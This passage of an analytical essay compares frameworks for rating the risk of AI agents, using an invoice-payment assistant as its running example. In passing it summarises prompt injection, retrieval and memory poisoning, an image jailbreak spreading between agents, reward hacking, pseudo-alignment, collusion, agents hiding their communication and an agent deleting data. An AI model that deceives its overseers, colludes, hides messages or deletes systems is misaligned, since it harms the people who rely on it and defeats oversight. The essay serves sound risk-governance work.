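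Each capability changes a different part of the model. Memory enlarges the state, because what the agent does today can depend on something it stored weeks ago. Tools enlarge the set of actions, planning changes how one state leads to another, and reflection changes the policy. Communication makes each agent's next step depend on messages from others. This shows fairly well why filtering the user's request stops being enough, but not that risk rises from one level to the next, since Su and colleagues describe the costs in words and give no way to calculate them. The model also has no term for a person's approval, although many people take autonomy to mean acting without it.

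The boundaries between the levels are also inconsistent. Su and colleagues put reward hacking at level 4 in their description of the levels but at level 3 in a table of capabilities. A separate grid, which crosses five abilities with the five levels, lists "reward exploitation" at level 2. Coordination among agents starts at level 4 in the description and at level 5 in the table. Tools first appear at level 3 in the table, but the grid lists misused tool access at level 2. The grid seems right here, because a voice assistant needs a tool to change a calendar.

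These discrepancies would matter to a company that chose its safeguards by level. For levels 1 and 2, Su and colleagues recommend measures such as input filters, limits on actions and manual override. They add ways to undo an agent's actions only at level 3, but a level 2 assistant that deletes the wrong appointments needs them too.

Level 5 agents are defined as sharing human values, but the main threat at this level is pseudo-alignment, in which an agent cooperates outwardly while pursuing other ends, so an agent that poses this threat doesn't meet the definition. Level 5 makes more sense if defined by how much freedom people might give an agent they believe, rightly or wrongly, to be aligned.

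This scale barely covers physical harm. Su and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that operate "entirely within digital environments", and none of the level 5 threats involves an injury or a broken machine. The grid lists one "physical error", at level 3, where an agent's execution doesn't match its plan. Above level 3, the new threats are mostly deception and loss of control. A level 5 agent confined to software could do less bodily harm than a simple program connected to a warehouse door.

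### Thinker, doer and society

Zhang and colleagues do include machines in their scheme, the Hierarchical Autonomy Evolution framework. They compare its levels to three historical revolutions, in thought, tools and society. They also rate impact on a four-class scale, which the last column of the table matches to the levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Threats | Class of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
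| 1, thinker (cognitive autonomy) | Perceives, reasons, plans and remembers | Indirect prompt injection, hijacked reasoning, corrupted memory | Cognitive bypass (a bad response with no lasting effect) or state corruption (a lasting false memory) |
| 2, doer (execution autonomy) | Acts through software tools and machines | Confused deputies, tool abuse, environmental damage, unsafe action chains | Reality breach (damaged files, lost money, stolen data, manipulated devices) |
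| 3, society (collective autonomy) | Exchanges messages, divides up roles and makes joint decisions with other agents | Malicious collusion, infection from agent to agent, systemic collapse | Systemic cascade (a failure that spreads through a network) |

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. An unsafe action chain is a series of steps that are individually harmless but harmful together. "Environmental damage" means damage to whatever surrounds the agent, from an operating system to a factory machine, and does not refer to pollution.

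Zhang and colleagues place the step from information leakage to physical harm at level 2. The summariser is a thinker, while the payer and the door controller are both doers, although only the door controller can crush a driver's hand. The reality-breach class is equally broad. It covers corrupted files, manipulated machines and even stolen data, which is information harm. In one passage, Zhang and colleagues call running a malicious script a "kinetic breach", although "kinetic" normally refers to physical force. The manager learns from the level that the assistant can change things outside itself, but not whether it can hurt anybody.

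Level 3, the top of the framework, still includes information harm. In one example, a privacy leak, one agent discloses flight details and another discloses payment records. Each disclosure is acceptable alone, but an outsider who combines them can work out where a particular employee is. Neither scale, then, shows harm becoming steadily more physical as the level rises.

### One invented account number

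Both surveys use hallucination as an example of how a familiar model fault changes when the model becomes an agent. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a false statement at the first of their three levels, a wrong operation at the second, and a falsehood that spreads among agents at the third.

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives as a poor scan. The model cannot read the bank account number and makes up a plausible one. At level 1, the summariser puts this number in its summary. A clerk who compares the summary with the scan can correct the number, but if the agent has stored it, the agent may repeat the error next month.

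At level 2 the payer writes the number into the supplier's record and sends £1,800 to that account. If the account exists, it belongs to a stranger, and the company has to try to recover its money.

At level 3 the payer also sends the number to the company's purchasing agent and to the agent that answers suppliers' questions. Both save it, and one passes it to an agent at a sister company. A clerk who later compares the records will find that they match, because they all come from the same guess.

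The steps can also come in a different order, with a falsehood spreading among agents before it leads to a wrong operation. In an example from Su and colleagues, an agent that manages computing infrastructure hallucinates a measurement and warns other agents of a problem. They trust the warning and move work between machines, which destabilises the system.

The harm also doesn't necessarily get worse with each step. Ten agents that copy a wrong account number into summaries may cost a company less than one agent that sends a payment to it. Additional agents can also catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that in MetaGPT, a system whose agents take roles such as architect, engineer and tester, checks between roles reduced hallucinations. They also cite experiments in which teams with a managing agent coped better with faulty members than flat teams or chains. If the company gave another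 agent the original scan and told it to check account numbers, the invented number might never reach the agent that makes payments.

Some researchers classify such faults by origin rather than by autonomy level. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides threats according to whether they come from flaws inside the agent, outside attackers or the agent's interactions. It then traces these threats to a few architectural weaknesses that recur across tasks. An invented account number would presumably count as an internal fault under this scheme, wherever it ended up. That is useful to a developer repairing the model, but the manager would still need to know whether the number could reach a payment.

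### How a fault passes between levels

The hallucination example fits Zhang and colleagues' more general claim that weaknesses at one level can trigger failures at the next. In their illustration, an attacker plants hostile text in the documents an agent consults. The agent retrieves the text, reasons from it, and writes and runs a malicious script, so the fault moves from thinking to acting. The agent then emails the script to other agents, which trust the sender, and the damage spreads through the network.

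This account explains why Zhang and colleagues put indirect prompt injection at level 1, although it does most of its harm at level 2. They classify it by the weakness it exploits, which is the model's failure to separate instructions from data. But their summary table lists InjecAgent, a study of injection attacks, at both levels, as a passing cognitive bypass at level 1 and as a reality breach at level 2. A manager looking up prompt injection for the payer would have to read both entries.

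There is good evidence that a fault in reasoning can lead to a harmful action. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that erroneous cognition "inevitably leads to deviations" when an agent carries out instructions, but their own evidence contradicts this. They cite AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment in which attackers hid instructions in the results of agents' tool calls. Against GPT-4o, the attacks produced the malicious action in up to 47.7% of cases, so more than half failed even in the worst setting. Their description of a level 2 agent also includes a permission check before each action. A payment cap or the clerk's refusal could stop the payer even after the model had accepted a fraudster's instructions.

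Failures can also start at a higher level. In the leak of flight and payment details, every agent reasons correctly and obeys its privacy rules, but the way their answers combine creates the weakness. In another case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an attacker overloads the agent that assigns tasks, which stops the agents that depend on it without the attacker needing to deceive any of them.

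Faults can also take routes other than the climb from thinking to acting to spreading. They can travel downwards, as when a hostile message from one agent corrupts the reasoning of the agent that receives it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop within a single agent: a bad decision changes something through a tool, the agent later observes the change, and the observation influences its next decision.

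### What the levels track

The levels in Zhang and colleagues' framework depend on an agent's capabilities and on how many agents work together, and much less on what people do. A payment agent that waits for the clerk's approval before every payment and one that runs unattended all weekend are both doers. For Feng and colleagues, only the first has a low level of autonomy.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines its levels by human oversight of transactions:

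- At level 0 the agent only gives advice, and people take every action.
- At level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve exceptions.
- At level 2 it makes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review them periodically.
- At level 3 people set goals and constraints but oversee no individual transaction.

The survey places "qualitatively new risks" at levels 2 and 3. On this scale, the payer crosses the important threshold when the clerk stops approving exceptions, but in Zhang and colleagues' framework it did so when the company gave it a payment tool. The company might make these changes months apart, and each deserves its own review.

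The levels are not really cumulative either. Zhang and colleagues present execution as a stage that follows cognition, but a program can act without planning well, or at all. For example, the company could have a model label each email "pay" or "ignore" and let a fixed script send the money. Agents can also form a society without being doers. In one system that Zhang and colleagues discuss at level 3, agents debate a question to correct each other's reasoning. This only requires exchanging text, so the group could agree on a false answer but could not delete a file.

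The case for a separate collective level rests partly on work about communication between agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, argues that agents from different organisations give attackers many more ways in when they work together. It classifies communication by whether the other party is a user, another agent or the agent's environment. Kong and colleagues successfully attacked systems that used two common protocols: MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Even a single agent is exposed to the MCP attacks if it uses that protocol, whether or not a person supervises it, because the danger comes from the connection.

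Zhang and colleagues call their framework the first to sort agents' security threats systematically by degree of autonomy. This claim is hard to accept, because their own comparison table lists Su and colleagues' survey, published nine months earlier, under autonomy, with five autonomy levels. Zhang and colleagues object that the earlier survey concentrates on single agents and treats groups of agents as an extension. The objection is partly fair, but Su and colleagues describe five risks of communication between agents, including poisoned shared memory and injected prompts that pass from one agent to another. The later framework adds a level for groups alone, with a longer account of collusion and collapse.

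### Experiments and inferences

The evidence behind the later framework is uneven. Zhang and colleagues' summary table assigns a threat and a class of impact to each of its 46 entries (17 at level 1, 13 at level 2 and 16 at level 3). Some of the works describe attacks that researchers carried out, while others show only that agents have a capability that someone might misuse or that might go wrong.

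Level 1 has the firmest support, because researchers can attack a model's reasoning or memory and check its answer. In PoisonedRAG, they added a small amount of hostile text to a collection that a model searched, and in up to 90% of cases the model gave the wrong answer they had chosen. MINJA planted false records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation, without access to the database. These experiments show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would work against a company with its own filters and checks.

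At level 2, the evidence for misuse of digital tools is fairly direct. In AgentHarm, which tests agents by asking them to do harmful things, some agents found unprotected databases and extracted sensitive records. Other tests are further from real operations. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools, so harmful actions have no real effect. Zhang and colleagues report that simulated database operations differ from real ones 15% to 30% of the time. The Replit incident is better evidence of data deletion than any simulation.

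The evidence is weakest for the step to physical harm. The table lists three works under environmental damage, all labelled "reality breach". One, OSWorld, tests whether agents can operate ordinary computers. Another presents agents that write and verify code for industrial controllers. Zhang and colleagues infer from these two that a mistaken agent may destroy data or damage machinery. Only the third is an attack, in which researchers used a specially designed object to divert a navigation agent from its route. They measured deviation from the path, not injury. In the text, Zhang and colleagues mostly describe what "may" happen with factory equipment and robots. Their inference is reasonable, since a machine that obeys bad commands can hurt someone, but it does not show how often agents issue such commands.

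Many experiments have studied Level 3 threats, mostly in artificial networks. In Agent Smith, researchers gave one agent an image altered to override its safety training. The agent passed the image on, and in simulations with up to a million agents the infection spread exponentially. A study of simulated social platforms found that fraud was more successful when agents collaborated more deeply. CoMAS, by contrast, is a method for helping agents improve by interacting. The suggestion that malicious groups would use it to develop better attacks comes from Zhang and colleagues, not from the CoMAS paper. ICLScan, which the table lists under systemic collapse, is a tool for detecting hidden triggers in models. The reference numbers for two other entries at this level lead to works on different subjects.

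Their main case from outside the laboratory is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They cite a 2026 paper reporting that agents there formed exclusive networks and developed encrypted communication and group ideologies. They do not identify any resulting damage to people or services.

Baek and colleagues distinguish documented threats from demonstrated ones in their method. They reviewed 66 studies of agent security and selected 22 that carried out at least one attack and released some of their materials, such as code or test data. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. Most of the attacks targeted prompts, memory or tools. There was less work on human oversight, threats to whole systems and harm that develops over a long period. Because they chose studies with public materials, these counts do not measure the whole field.

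Their taxonomy records which part of the agent an attack affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and which arrangement of agents researchers have tested it in. It has no levels of autonomy. One of its 32 families of threats covers unsafe movements by machines and attacks on sensors, with physical safety among the properties at stake. The only arrangement recorded for that family is a single agent.

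## How much an agent decides and how much it can do

The manager can make the invoice assistant safer by having the clerk check more of its work, or by giving it fewer and weaker tools. Checking mainly affects how likely a mistake is to happen and to go unnoticed. The kind and severity of harm a mistake causes depend mainly on the tools and on how easily someone can undo what the assistant does with them. Singapore's framework sorts its risk factors in much the same way.

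The division isn't perfect, because autonomy also affects severity. A wrong payment is harder to recover if nobody notices it for a month than if the clerk spots it within the hour. Each extra tool also gives the model another chance to choose wrongly, and perhaps another source of hidden instructions. Still, the summariser can't operate a door, so it can't lower one on a driver even if the clerk stops paying attention.

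### Agency, autonomy and action-space

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, how much an agent decides, from agency, how much it can do, and treat them as separate levers for governing agents. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an AI system to act. An agent with few tools has little agency, so their example of an unsupervised calculator agent has low agency but high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

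"Agency" is still used for both what a system can pursue and what it can reach. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits "agency" to the capacity to act purposefully towards goals, and uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and other systems within the agent's reach. Action space is the more useful idea for a manager. A company cannot easily change how well a model plans, but it can quickly withdraw a permission, and it can also write narrower ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that permissions name people as well as resources, since access to a shared calendar does not include authority to cancel somebody else's meeting.

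*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency. The last column shows how they apply to the invoice assistant.

| Level of agency | What the agent can do | As an invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, model-only | Work on text that someone supplies | Summarises an invoice the clerk pastes in |
| 2, internal | Use safe local tools | Checks that the sums add up |
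| 3, read-only | Read outside sources without changing them | Searches the mailbox |
| 4, reversible | Write drafts and pending records | Prepares a payment for the clerk to release |
| 5, commit | Make changes that are costly to undo | Sends the payment |

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Requiring the clerk's approval may stop a bad payment, but it doesn't make a payment easier to recover once it has been sent. The company can, however, lower the agent's agency from level 5 to level 4 by replacing the payment tool with one that only prepares payments.

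Feng and colleagues describe agency and autonomy as independent. Safin and Balta agree that a designer can set each one separately, but argue that designers should consider the two together. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the agent needs a set of actions it can handle reliably alone. Safin and Balta consider two unequal combinations workable. A "supertool" can send formal notices or update official records, but a person triggers every step. An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation unattended and posts briefings, but cannot alter any official record. An agent that completes a whole procurement process alone, including updates to official records, would be the most valuable and the hardest to justify deploying.

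They draw curves through equally acceptable combinations, but present them as a sketch, without a formula. The top level of agency is also very broad. It covers both a $20 payment and a $2 million one, and it would have to include the door controller because the scale has no level for physical action.

### Efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy on a separate scale, based on how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people.

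Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from E.0 to E.5 by combining four degrees of impact with three types of environment. An agent may only observe, have a minor impact that is usually local and temporary, have an intermediate impact that is substantial and lasting, or have a comprehensive impact that approaches full control of the environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and an operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on material objects directly.

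| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In their examples, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at autonomy level A.3. AlphaGo's efficacy is only E.1, because it can change nothing beyond a game, while Claude's is E.3. A Waymo self-driving car is rated A.4 and E.4. A company can move the same model a long way up the efficacy scale by connecting it to new tools, without changing how much it decides alone.

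The payer is difficult to place because it sends money through a bank's software, with no person in between, but doesn't move any material object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel meet the same difficulty with Claude, which they describe as acting mainly in a mediated environment, although it can also act more directly through other software. This gap is a problem because infrastructure harm usually happens through software. The summariser is easier to place, but it is easy to misgrade as E.0 because it only reads the mailbox. E.2 is a better grade because its summary can mislead the clerk.

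Very different agents can also get the same grade. The door controller is E.3 because it has a minor impact in a physical environment. A program with complete control of a simulation is also E.3, although its operator may be able to reset the simulation, while an injury to a driver's hand can't be undone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics, and suggest that users may need to adjust the weights or add speed, scale and reversibility.

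They also mention empowerment, a possible measure, from 0 to 1, of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. This would suit a robot in a room better than the payer. If the payer sends money to a stranger's account that it cannot see, it will never sense most of the harm.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by reversibility, from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, the most restrictive. An action belongs in R1 only if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. This requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the person or program responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. R2 allows the restored state to differ from the earlier one to a limited extent that the responsible party accepts.

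Intentionally sending content to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it. Information harm can therefore be harder to reverse than infrastructure harm. A company with a good backup may recover a deleted database in an hour, but it can't take back a price list that a competitor has read. Reversibility is distinct from severity. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, while many irreversible actions, such as sending a routine email, hardly matter.

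Their draft registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. The intermediate ratings did not hold up well on review. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and matched the draft on 75, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft placed in R1, but Sufi gave that class to only two. Some differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and on who could perform the recovery. Sufi was a co-author and had AI assistance, so the review was not an independent check, but it gives little reason to think that people can judge reversibility from a tool's description.

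Whether an agent's action can be undone can also change with time. In file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a colleague's later edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. A procedure that merged the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. *Revisable by Design* (2026) is more optimistic and gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. This ratio could help a company choose which tasks to delegate, but the file experiments suggest that a ratio set at the start may soon be wrong.

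### A profile in place of a level

If autonomy, efficacy and reversibility all matter, a rating could report several properties separately. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) do this in *INSYTE* with eight scales, each from 0 to 5, drawn as the spokes of a radar chart. They object that a single level combines unrelated properties. A single level also lets a seller present a system as low in autonomy, and therefore low in risk, without mentioning features that make it hard to supervise.

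One example is CLARA, an assistant that calls patients, for instance to check for complications after surgery. Version 3 holds the conversation and flags patients who need attention. Version 4 can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine.

| Scale | What a higher level means | CLARA 3 | CLARA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Fewer explicit instructions on how to reach the goal | 3 | 4 |
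| Adaptiveness | Copes with more uncertainty and change | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth | Performs more types of task | 2 | 4 |
| Depth | Performs more complex, many-layered tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | Deals with more kinds of people, objects and rules | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | Works amid faster, larger or more frequent change | 3 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | Needs a person to step in less often | 4 | 5 |
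| Independence from oversight | Needs less monitoring | 2 | 1 |

The new version has more tools and does far more, but it is less independent of oversight because regulation requires clinicians to review its main decisions and the actions that follow from them. A single level of autonomy could not show both changes. The same pattern appears in a set of driving components, where automatic emergency braking scores 2 for independence from oversight and a far more complex system for crossing junctions scores 0.

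Porter and colleagues' framework has eight scales with six levels each, which allows 1,679,616 different profiles, but users still have to agree on a system's level on each scale. Porter and colleagues give CLARA 4 the highest score for independence from intervention, which they define as needing no human intervention, but they also explain that a clinician signs off the tasks that follow the call. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work, though some found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels. The reported results cover ease and usefulness, but not whether different people gave the same system the same profile.

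None of the eight scales measures severity or reversibility, which is the larger omission for a risk rating. Breadth rises when CLARA gains new types of task, whether those are sending appointment reminders or prescribing opioids. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from a profile, but give no formula.

### A simple model of expected harm

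Splitting likelihood into the chance of an error and the chance that nobody catches it in time shows how oversight and action-space combine. The expected harm is then a sum over all the agent's actions:

expected harm = Σ pᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that action i is wrong, cᵢ is the probability that someone catches an error in that action, and Lᵢ is the loss if nobody does. Autonomy mainly affects pᵢ and cᵢ, while the action space and the reversibility of actions mainly affect Lᵢ.

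In this illustrative comparison, two agents each take 500 actions, of which 1% are wrong. The first can only read, and nobody reviews its work. The second can take irreversible actions, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors.

| | Unreviewed, read-only | Reviewed, irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 5 | 5 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 0% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 1 |
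| Loss per error | $100 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm | $500 | $100,000 |

The agent with less autonomy is expected to do 200 times as much harm as the read-only agent. The reviewer would have to catch 99.9% of its errors to bring its expected harm down to $500. Without review, though, its expected harm would be $500,000, so the reviewer still prevents $400,000 of losses, compared with the $400 the same reviewer would prevent by checking the read-only agent.

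Making actions reversible can reduce harm more than making the reviewer somewhat better. Suppose the company could undo nine in ten of the second agent's uncaught errors for $500 each. The average loss per uncaught error would fall from $100,000 to $10,450, and so would the expected harm, because one error is still expected to get through. But the company could undo an error only after someone noticed it.

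Different assumed losses could reverse the ranking. A read-only agent that summarises medical records may cause losses far above $100 per error, and some irreversible actions do little harm. The comparison shows only that low autonomy doesn't guarantee low risk.

### Where the model fails

The formula gives an average, which can be misleading when errors share a cause. If the second agent's errors are independent, there is about a 37% chance that none gets through in 500 actions, and many losses are unlikely. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a change in the invoice format makes all 500 actions wrong, and a 20% chance that the reviewer then misses the whole pattern. The expected harm is still $100,000, but the company loses nothing in 998 cases out of 1,000 and loses $50 million in each of the other two.

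The reviewer's 80% catch rate can also change, since someone with 500 approvals to give may soon start rubber-stamping them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns of this consent fatigue and recommends batching low-risk actions, then pausing before the first consequential change and showing exactly what it will do. Reviewers may also be most likely to miss the model's convincing errors, so a catch rate measured on obvious mistakes would be too high.

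The formula treats each action separately, but an agent's actions depend on one another. If a task needs 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of tasks will contain an error. That error can then change later steps. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and bases everything afterwards on it. An early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, so its full harm includes much of what follows.

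The formula also misses unsafe chains of actions. For example, an agent that reads a customer's file and then opens a web page could send the file's contents to whoever runs the page. Waghmare and Sufi tested rules for requesting approval on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule based only on whether a call read or wrote data would have required approval before 18 of those actions. A rule that also considered what the agent had read earlier in the session would have required it before all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule added nine approval requests to a total of about 1,900. It caught the 11 additional harmful actions only because it treated web requests as a possible way for data to leave. The agents were not rerun to see what they would have done after a refusal.

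The company also cannot estimate the probability of rare catastrophes from ordinary use. Suppose an action could cause a $10 million loss. If the chance is one in a million per action, 500 actions add $5,000 to the expected harm. If the chance is one in 10,000, they add $500,000. Even at the higher rate, about 95% of runs of 500 actions would pass without a disaster, so a month without one gives the manager almost no evidence about which figure is right. A company that cannot survive a $10 million loss has good reason to avoid it even when the average loss looks acceptable.

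### TrustX ARC and the highest score

Two scoring schemes from July 2026 are meant to turn these considerations into a risk tier. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a company scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One specific task | The whole enterprise |
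| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
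| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Combines data across sessions or infers from it |
| Data egress paths | Tightly limited outputs | Several tools or external routes |

The company also chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if any score is 3 or its autonomy level is 5. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 if any score is 2 and in Tier 1 if every score is 1, although autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline case to Tier 2.

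ARC also calculates an average score and sets a threshold of 1.5 between the lower tiers, but in practice the highest score alone determines the tier. An agent that scores 1 throughout has an average of exactly 1, and any agent with a higher average has at least one score of 2 or 3.

Averaging an agent's scores can hide a serious risk. ARC's illustrative physical agent, such as an autonomous vehicle, scores 3 for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility, but its average is only 1.92, lower than the 2.08 of an agent that calls outside software tools. Low scores for memory and data access bring the average down despite the danger to people nearby. The paper argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

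That principle works better for severity than for autonomy. In the expected-harm model, a very small loss does offset a high chance that nobody catches an error. ARC's rule puts the unsupervised calculator agent in the same top tier as an unsupervised vehicle, because both are at autonomy level 5. A manager can see from the tier that some property is high, but has to look at the twelve scores to find out whether that property concerns supervision, data or physical danger.

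The results depend heavily on who fills in the form. ARC's example commerce agent makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which means read-only or advisory, and 1 for reversibility, and is placed in Tier 2. Under the paper's rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3. A manager who copied the example's scores and one who followed the rubric could therefore place the same payment agent in different tiers.

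### Recursive Governance and the weight of tools

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for each agent in a financial institution's inventory. The score combines the agent's impact I, from 1 to 10, with its autonomy A, from 1 (every action needs approval) to 5 (no individual action is reviewed). It also gives each tool a weight. Most of the paper treats the inventory as a graph, in which a failure in one agent blocks the agents that depend on it.

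| Type of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, internal | 0.5 | Searching a data warehouse |
| Read-only, external | 1.0 | Reading market prices |
| Write, reversible | 2.5 | Creating a draft |
| Write, irreversible | 5.0 | Executing a trade |

Adding up the weights gives too much importance to the number of tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an indexer with 60 internal read-only tools whose weights total 30, while the weights of their trading agent's tools total 13. Judged by tools alone, an agent that searches documents looks more than twice as risky as one that can make trades. Safin and Balta avoid this by counting a tool towards agency only if it lets the agent achieve something new, so a sixtieth way to search the same documents might not count.

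Adding impact times autonomy to the tool total puts the trading agent back in front:

simple score = (I × A) + total tool weight

The indexer has I = 2 and A = 1, so it scores 2 + 30 = 32. The trading agent has I = 10 and A = 5, so it scores 50 + 13 = 63. In the rest of Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory, the simple score puts the indexer above three of the six middle-tier agents but well below all four in the top tier, so they overstate the problem when they say it would wrongly rank the indexer near the top tier. The indexer would need more than 120 read-only tools to overtake the trading agent. Still, the score has an obvious fault, because it rises whenever someone connects another document store.

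Their corrected formula caps the tool total at 20 and gives it less weight:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(total tool weight, 20)

The indexer now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the trading agent scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, out of a maximum of 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in Tier 1, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest tier here but the lowest in ARC, so a company that uses both schemes has to say which scheme a tier number comes from.

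The correction limits the effect of a long list of tools but doesn't fix the tool score. After the cap, the indexer still gets 8 points for its tools and the trading agent only 5.2. Four irreversible tools also reach the cap, so an agent with four tools for making trades and wire transfers gets the same tool score as the indexer.

Review greatly lowers the corrected score. For an agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score, the corrected score is 35 with no review (A = 5), which is in the highest tier, and 13.4 when a reviewer must approve every action (A = 1), which is in the lowest. Dividing the impact term by five is equivalent to assuming that the reviewer catches 80% of errors, as in the illustrative model. Losses in that model differed by a factor of 1,000, but the impact scale allows a factor of 10 at most. The reduction for review is therefore about the same in the formula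 as in the model, but the formula compresses the range of losses that the reviewer might miss.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring also partly counts autonomy twice. They reserve an impact score of 10 for agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, then multiply it by a separate score for the lack of human review.

### What supports the weights

Neither paper derives its weights from losses that agents have caused. Narayanan and Nagaraj state that the cap of 20 is a design parameter chosen for their simulation, and that an institution would need to calibrate it against operational data. They offer no measurements showing that an irreversible tool is ten times as risky as an internal read-only one. Their simulation uses 17 invented agents and no language model. It tests how failures spread through the graph and whether a monitor detects artificial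 changes in the agents' reasoning, but not whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

Their claim that a long list of tools can never move an agent out of the lowest tier also depends on the chosen weights. If impact and autonomy had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the tier boundaries stayed at the same percentages of the maximum, the indexer would score 14.6, above the boundary of 11.6, and move to the middle tier.

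ARC takes its dimensions from established governance frameworks, which is some reason to think they cover recognised concerns. But that doesn't show that a 3 for long-term memory deserves the same response as a 3 for irreversible action. According to the paper, its example scores are illustrative, and users' interpretations may lead to different results. *AURA* (2025), another agent risk score, is more flexible because it lets users weight each dimension, but the weights still need to be justified.

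Even with correct weights, a company would need consistent ratings for the formula. Waghmare and Sufi's review gives reason to doubt that it could get them, because reclassifying a tool from reversible to irreversible doubles its weight in the Recursive Governance score. Two people who disagree about whether a colleague might already have read a file could give the same tool weights of 2.5 and 5.

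A bank could test either scheme by scoring its agents in advance, then recording their errors, how many of those errors reviewers caught, and what the rest cost. It could then check whether agents with higher scores caused larger losses, and whether the score predicted losses better than a count of each agent's tools that can take irreversible actions.

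## From leaked data to deleted systems and disrupted services

The damage an agent can do with a database tool depends on its permissions. If the payer's account can only read the accounts database, a bad query may reveal a supplier's prices, but if the account has administrator rights, a bad command may erase the database. Security engineers describe such damage in terms of three properties a computer system should preserve. Confidentiality means only people and programs entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means data and software stay accurate and change only in authorised ways. Availability means people entitled to use a system can use it when they need to.

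These properties match the kinds of harm only roughly. A loss of confidentiality is information harm, and a loss of availability is infrastructure harm, but a loss of integrity can be either, depending on whether the error ends up in a summary or in the supplier records.

### What each permission adds

Suppose the company adds permissions to the invoice assistant one at a time. Each one brings a new worst outcome.

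| Permission added | Property newly at risk | Worst digital outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox and accounts | Confidentiality | One supplier learns what the company pays another |
| Write to the accounts | Integrity | Wrong bank details replace the right ones, and later payments go astray |
| Administer the database | Availability | The database and its backups disappear, or nobody can log in |
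| Connect to outside networks | All three, for other organisations | The assistant uses a password it found in an email to alter a supplier's own systems |

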